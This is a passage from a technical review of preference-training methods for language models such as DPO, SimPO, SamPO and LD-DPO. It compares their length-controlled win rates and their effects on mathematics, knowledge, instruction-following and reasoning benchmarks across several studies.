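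Giving every method the same settings does not tune them all equally well. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used a beta of 0.1 for all methods and found SimPO worst on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters but best at 7 billion. With that beta and the study's margin of 0.5, SimPO's target is to make the chosen answer's typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's. In Meng's tuned settings, the factor was between 1.1 and 2.2.

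*ξ-DPO* (2026) also finds SimPO's beta and margin hard to set. It replaces them with a single parameter that developers can calculate from the reward gaps before training.

The later comparisons do not show that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO, although Raheja and Pochhi write that it does and recommend it as the default for most developers.

### Whether shorter answers can raise the controlled rate by themselves

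A model could in principle raise its length-controlled win rate just by writing less, if the correction overestimates how much the judge penalizes short answers. Suppose a model's answers are all shorter than the baseline's by one standard deviation of the length difference, and the regression estimates a length coefficient of 0.5. The length term is then 0.5 × tanh(−1) = −0.38. Setting it to zero raises a raw win rate of 30% to about 39%. If the judge did not penalize the shorter answers, this nine-point gain comes entirely from the error in the correction.

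Such an overestimate is possible because the regression can attribute to length some wins that came from covering more material. This lowers the scores of models that usually write more than the baseline and raises the scores of those that usually write less.

Shorter answers often fail to raise the length-controlled win rate. All four models compared earlier had lower rates when Dubois and colleagues asked them to be concise than when they asked for detail. In Liu's experiments, R-DPO's answers were 34% shorter than DPO's on Llama-3-8B-Base and 18% shorter on Qwen2-7B-Base, but its rate was lower on both.

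In all six of Liu's settings, the average answer lengths of R-DPO and LD-DPO differed by no more than 13 tokens, but LD-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 1.9 to 4.7 points higher. A bonus for brevity would have helped both methods about equally, so it cannot explain this difference, though LD-DPO's extra tuning might. None of these studies tested directly for such a bonus by shortening a fixed set of answers without removing content and scoring both versions.

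### Evidence from people

Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO with human annotators. They trained one version of a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-72B model with DPO and another with SamPO. The SamPO version was trained for one epoch on about 480,000 preference samples. Thirty annotators marked answers to 500 to 1,000 difficult prompts per task as acceptable or incorrect.

| Task | Acceptable answers, starting model | Acceptable answers, DPO | Acceptable answers, SamPO |
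|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.3% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| Logical reasoning | 69.5% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Role-play | 59.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| Average | 70.0% | 72.0% | 78.2% |

The 10.3-point gain over DPO in logical reasoning is too large to be sampling error, even with only 500 prompts. The 2.2-point gain in reading comprehension could easily be chance. Since both versions were trained from the same model, the loss function is the most likely reason for the difference, although some doubt remains because each version was trained only once.

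The test cannot show whether people preferred shorter answers. Lu and colleagues give no answer lengths for these models, and annotators counted a correct answer as acceptable whatever its length. If anything, the result is more relevant to quality, because annotators who only check whether an answer is acceptable have less reason to reward length. SamPO may have helped by changing which tokens contribute to the updates, without making the answers much shorter.

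Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO, relying only on automated benchmarks during development, and then submitted the best version to Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users judge the models. The original model ranked 36th. As of September 16, 2024, the SimPO version ranked 25th, ahead of every other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. SimPO therefore improved the model's standing with users as well as its benchmark scores, though not necessarily by as much.

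This result does not show that users prefer shorter answers either. The SimPO version's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were on average 17% longer than the original's (1,833 characters versus 1,571), so users who like longer answers could have contributed to its rise.

Nor can the ranking separate SimPO from preference training in general, because Meng and colleagues report no Arena result for their DPO version of the same model. On the automated benchmarks, that version achieved most of the same improvement:

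| Model | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| With DPO | 67.8% | 58.9% |
| With SimPO | 72.4% | 59.1% |

DPO achieves 78% of SimPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 99% of its gain on Arena-Hard, so a DPO version would probably have moved up the Arena ranking too.

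## Effects on mathematics, knowledge and instruction following

Win rates depend on a judge's preferences, so researchers also test whether a length-corrected model keeps abilities that a program can score. They mostly use GSM8K for school mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions and IFEval for instruction following. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a gap of two or three points between methods may be due to chance.

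### School mathematics in the SimPO experiments

Meng and colleagues tested the models from all their settings on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Setting | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
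| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 68.7 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 55.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 |

On Llama-3-Instruct, the score fell by 19 points with DPO, 25 with R-DPO and 18 with SimPO, so correcting for length did not prevent the drop. Shorter answers probably did not cause it, since DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were only 2% shorter than the starting model's.

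CPO and ORPO lost much less in this setting. Both add a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen answer, but only ORPO normalizes for length, so the supervised term is the more likely reason. The term does not guarantee a small loss, however, since RRHF also has one and its score on Mistral-Base fell to 4.8.

In the setting with the stronger reward model, adding the supervised term to SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut the length-controlled win rate to 41.4%. The model recovered about two thirds of its loss in mathematics but lost almost half of its gain in chat.

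Meng and colleagues suggest that preference training can widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers without making the chosen answer more likely. This would do the most harm in mathematics, where changing one token can make a solution wrong. Adding a supervised term to the loss would counteract the effect. But their training data mainly concern helpfulness, so few pairs can have differed by a single wrong digit. The supervised term may instead have kept the model closer to its starting point in every respect.

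DPO, R-DPO and SimPO had little effect on knowledge, changing MMLU scores by at most 1.7 points in any setting. TruthfulQA scores usually improved. SimPO produced the largest gain, raising Llama-3-Base's score from 45.3 to 59.5, while DPO raised it to 53.5. Meng and colleagues suspect that some of the preference data reward truthfulness.

### The learning-rate trade-off

Meng and colleagues ran the learning-rate tests described earlier because users had complained that the released Llama-3 SimPO models were worse at mathematics and knowledge questions. The table sets the win rates beside scores from versions of GSM8K and MMLU without worked examples:

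| Model | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1% | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 67.8% | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.7% | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, $8 \times 10^{-7}$ (released) | 72.4% | 88.0 | 72.2 |
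| SimPO, $10^{-6}$ | 71.0% | 87.4 | 71.5 |

On Llama-3, SimPO's first 18.6-point gain in win rate came with a 1.5-point drop in mathematics. Doubling the learning rate raised the win rate by another 9.1 points but lowered the mathematics score by a further 19.6. Because the loss function stayed the same, both SimPO's highest win rate and its damage to mathematics depend partly on the learning rate. A fair comparison would évaluate DPO and SimPO at equal mathematics scores, but Meng and colleagues did not vary DPO's learning rate in this experiment.

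The lower learning rate also seems to have fewer drawbacks than the supervised term. At $5 \times 10^{-7}$, SimPO had a higher win rate than SimPO with the added term and lost less in mathematics, although the two mathematics scores come from different versions of the test.

Gemma 2 showed no such trade-off at any of the three rates. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two model families but do not identify it.

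Training settings also appear to affect mathematical performance. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that ORPO's recommended learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ seriously damaged it and that about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ worked better. ORPO's supervised term evidently does not protect a model from a learning rate that is too high.

*GroupDPO* (2026) compares groups of answers instead of pairs. An Olmo 3 7B model trained this way with a beta of 2 and no supervised term averaged 38.2 on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps, but scored zero on all six after 1,139 steps. With the supervised term, the same beta gave an average of 46.5 at the end of training, and a beta of 10 gave 50.4.

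### How much of the loss depends on the test

Before any further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7 and 78.5 on the two versions of GSM8K that Meng's group used, 75.1 in the evaluation by Lu and colleagues, and 82.6 in the one by Liu and colleagues. The measured drop after training varies even more. Lu and colleagues tested a SimPO model released by Meng's group, apparently the one that had fallen to 50.7. It scored 72.9 on their version of the test, which included eight worked examples, about two points below the starting model.

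Liu and colleagues found little damage from any method. Across their six starting models, the largest drop on GSM8K was 2.7 points, for R-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Base. SimPO lowered that model's score from 56.3 to 54.4, compared with a drop from 46.3 to 31.5 in Meng's experiments. The learning rate cannot explain this difference, because the two groups used similar rates and Liu's group made more updates. The difference may come from the supervised stage before preference training or from the test itself. Meng and colleagues list a mismatched chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's, as a possible cause of the drops they saw.

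The format of answers can greatly affect benchmark scores. Li reports that a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, before further training, solved 62.9% of GSM8K problems when the scoring program searched flexibly for the answer, but only 10.7% when the answer had to follow a set format. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, describes an extra round of DPO that trained only the formatting of answers and raised the score on Chinese university entrance questions from 57.1 to 63.7. A lower GSM8K score may therefore mean that a model reasons worse or that it now presents its answers differently, and the published scores seldom separate the two.

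The choice of test can also make a drop in performance look smaller than it is. The SimPO model released later lost only 0.6 points on the first version of MMLU that Meng's group used, but 6.8 points on the version without worked examples.

### Losses without a length correction

Plain DPO can reduce a model's mathematical performance even when the training pairs are mathematical. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), it lowered GSM8K scores by 7.0, 16.2 and 61.0 points on three models and raised them by 0.9 on a fourth. A variant that compares single steps of a solution instead of whole solutions gained between 0.1 and 1.9 points on the same four models. The difference may arise because whole-solution comparisons also penalize the correct steps in a rejected answer.

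DPO does not always harm mathematics, however. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs built from GSM8K's own training problems:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Every method improved on the starting model, which suggests that the content of the pairs matters more than the form of the loss. Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at the smaller size, with five runs each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. SimPO's unsuitable beta and margin, described earlier, may explain this. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5.

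In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), DPO and SimPO scored nearly the same on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, with 37.6 and 37.7 on Mistral-7B and 34.7 and 36.1 on a second model. But on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the Mistral DPO model scored 22.7, no better than guessing, while the SimPO model scored 60.9. Since the DPO model still solved about as many math problems as the SimPO model, it had more likely lost the ability to handle the multiple-choice format than most of its knowledge.

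*LSC-DPO* (2026) repeats the tests from the SimPO paper and finds that the effects vary by task and model family. The DPO variant it presents did not lower GSM8K scores on either family tested.

### Instruction following

Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with several losses and tested them on IFEval as well as mathematics:

| Method | GSM8K, Tulu2-13B | IFEval, Tulu2-13B | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
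|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 37.2 | 75.1 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 43.4 | 43.2 | 75.6 | 51.8 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 41.9 | 44.4 | 75.6 | 65.8 |
| R-DPO | 40.7 | 45.8 | 76.1 | 46.8 |
| SimPO | 29.6 | 47.2 | 75.1 | 60.4 |
| SamPO | 41.6 | 45.3 | 76.6 | 57.0 |

On Tulu2-13B, SimPO had the best IFEval score and by far the worst GSM8K score, so a single average would hide the difference. SimPO used a higher learning rate on this model than on Llama, where its mathematics score did not change. This fits the trade-off Meng's group found. But the other methods used almost the same settings on Tulu2 and their mathematics scores did not fall, so a high learning rate seems to harm SimPO more.

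On Tulu2, SamPO scored 1.9 points lower than DPO on GSM8K and 2.1 points higher on IFEval, but both differences could be due to chance. On Llama, SamPO improved IFEval by about five points over DPO without a loss in mathematics performance. MMLU scores barely changed on either model. All the methods in the table improved TruthfulQA scores, and SamPO's were the highest, at 41.4 on Tulu2 and 41.1 on Llama, compared with 39.7 and 40.4 for DPO.

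Brevity alone does not explain the IFEval results. Llama models trained with R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO gave answers of almost equal length on AlpacaEval 2 (375 to 377 tokens), yet their IFEval scores ranged from 46.8 to 60.4.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* examines stricter output formats, using three tasks on company filings. Its LN-DPO training included a supervised term and was run with eight random seeds. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points when the model had to extract three fields from a passage, by 3.5 points when it had to write a tool call, and by 30 points when it had to reply with one of five labels and nothing else.

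In most of the training pairs, the preferred answer was analytical and around 200 words long, and the rejected one was shorter, with the facts removed. None of the pairs covered the labeling task. The results suggest that performance drops more on tasks whose format is further from the style of the preferred answers, though three tasks are too few to establish this. Normalization and a supervised term together did not prevent the damage. The study included no training runs without them, so it is unclear whether they reduced it.

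Exact matching would have changed the result for extraction. Partway through training, it gave an average accuracy of 61.6%, because many answers had "Item 1" where the key had "1", or the reverse. Counting such answers as correct gave 98.8%.

### Reasoning and tasks that need long answers

Liu and colleagues claim that LD-DPO improves reasoning. Their main evidence is ProofWriter, a set of logic problems that take from one to more than five steps. The scores are in percent:

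| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Base | 48.7 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 47.1 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 52.8 | 48.9 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.2 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Base | 54.5 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 53.0 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 58.1 | 59.1 | 58.0 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

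LD-DPO beat DPO on all six models, by up to three points. But compared with the starting models, it gained more than two points only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it lost 1.4 on Llama-3-8B-Base. Much of its advantage over DPO therefore comes from avoiding losses that DPO causes. Liu and colleagues attribute those losses to false steps in long chains of reasoning, and show two examples in which DPO's longer chain ends in a wrong answer.

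A test on a stronger model gives a different picture. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The chosen solutions averaged about 25,000 characters and the rejected ones about 23,000. The tests include AIME, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

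| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens, AIME | Tokens, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.8 | 64.2 | 72.8 | 10,269 | 1,073 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 12,260 | 1,363 |
| LD-DPO, alpha 0.3 | 77.5 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 11,533 | 1,307 |

LD-DPO limited the growth in length but did not reverse it, and scores on mathematics and programming held steady or improved. The one-point gap on AIME is too small to be meaningful, since AIME has only 30 problems. Tian and colleagues attribute DPO's 13-point drop on IFEval to verbosity. But LD-DPO's answers to the same prompts scored almost 15 points higher than DPO's while being only 4% shorter, so something besides length must have differed.

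An explicit length penalty may do more harm than reduced weights. The Ling team found that a length-regularized DPO shortened answers but performed worse than plain DPO, especially on mathematics and programming. They suggest that the penalty suppresses the training signal from the long solutions that hard problems need. R-DPO's formula shows how this could happen. If the correct solution is 2,000 tokens longer than the wrong one, an alpha of 0.005 adds 10 to the expression inside $\sigma$. If the margin starts at zero, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.00005, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

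Length normalization does not impose a penalty on each token. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 47.3 across benchmarks with LN-DPO and 46.2 with DPO, up from 42.6. Normalization helped most in mathematics and programming.

Whether shortening answers lowers accuracy also depends on how long they were originally. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length in reinforcement learning. For many combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with length up to a peak and then leveled off or fell. In these cases, shortening answers lowers accuracy only if it takes them below the peak length.

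Some researchers use preference training to shorten reasoning on purpose. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025), well-tuned DPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 33%. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO shortened GSM8K solutions by 52% and 41%, but both lowered accuracy on that benchmark.

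*ChainPrune* (2026) analyzes why DPO and SimPO can weaken reasoning when the chosen solution is always the shorter one. In its account, the two solutions often share mathematical steps, so training against the longer one can also lower the probability of steps that a correct answer needs. This resembles the likelihood displacement explained earlier.
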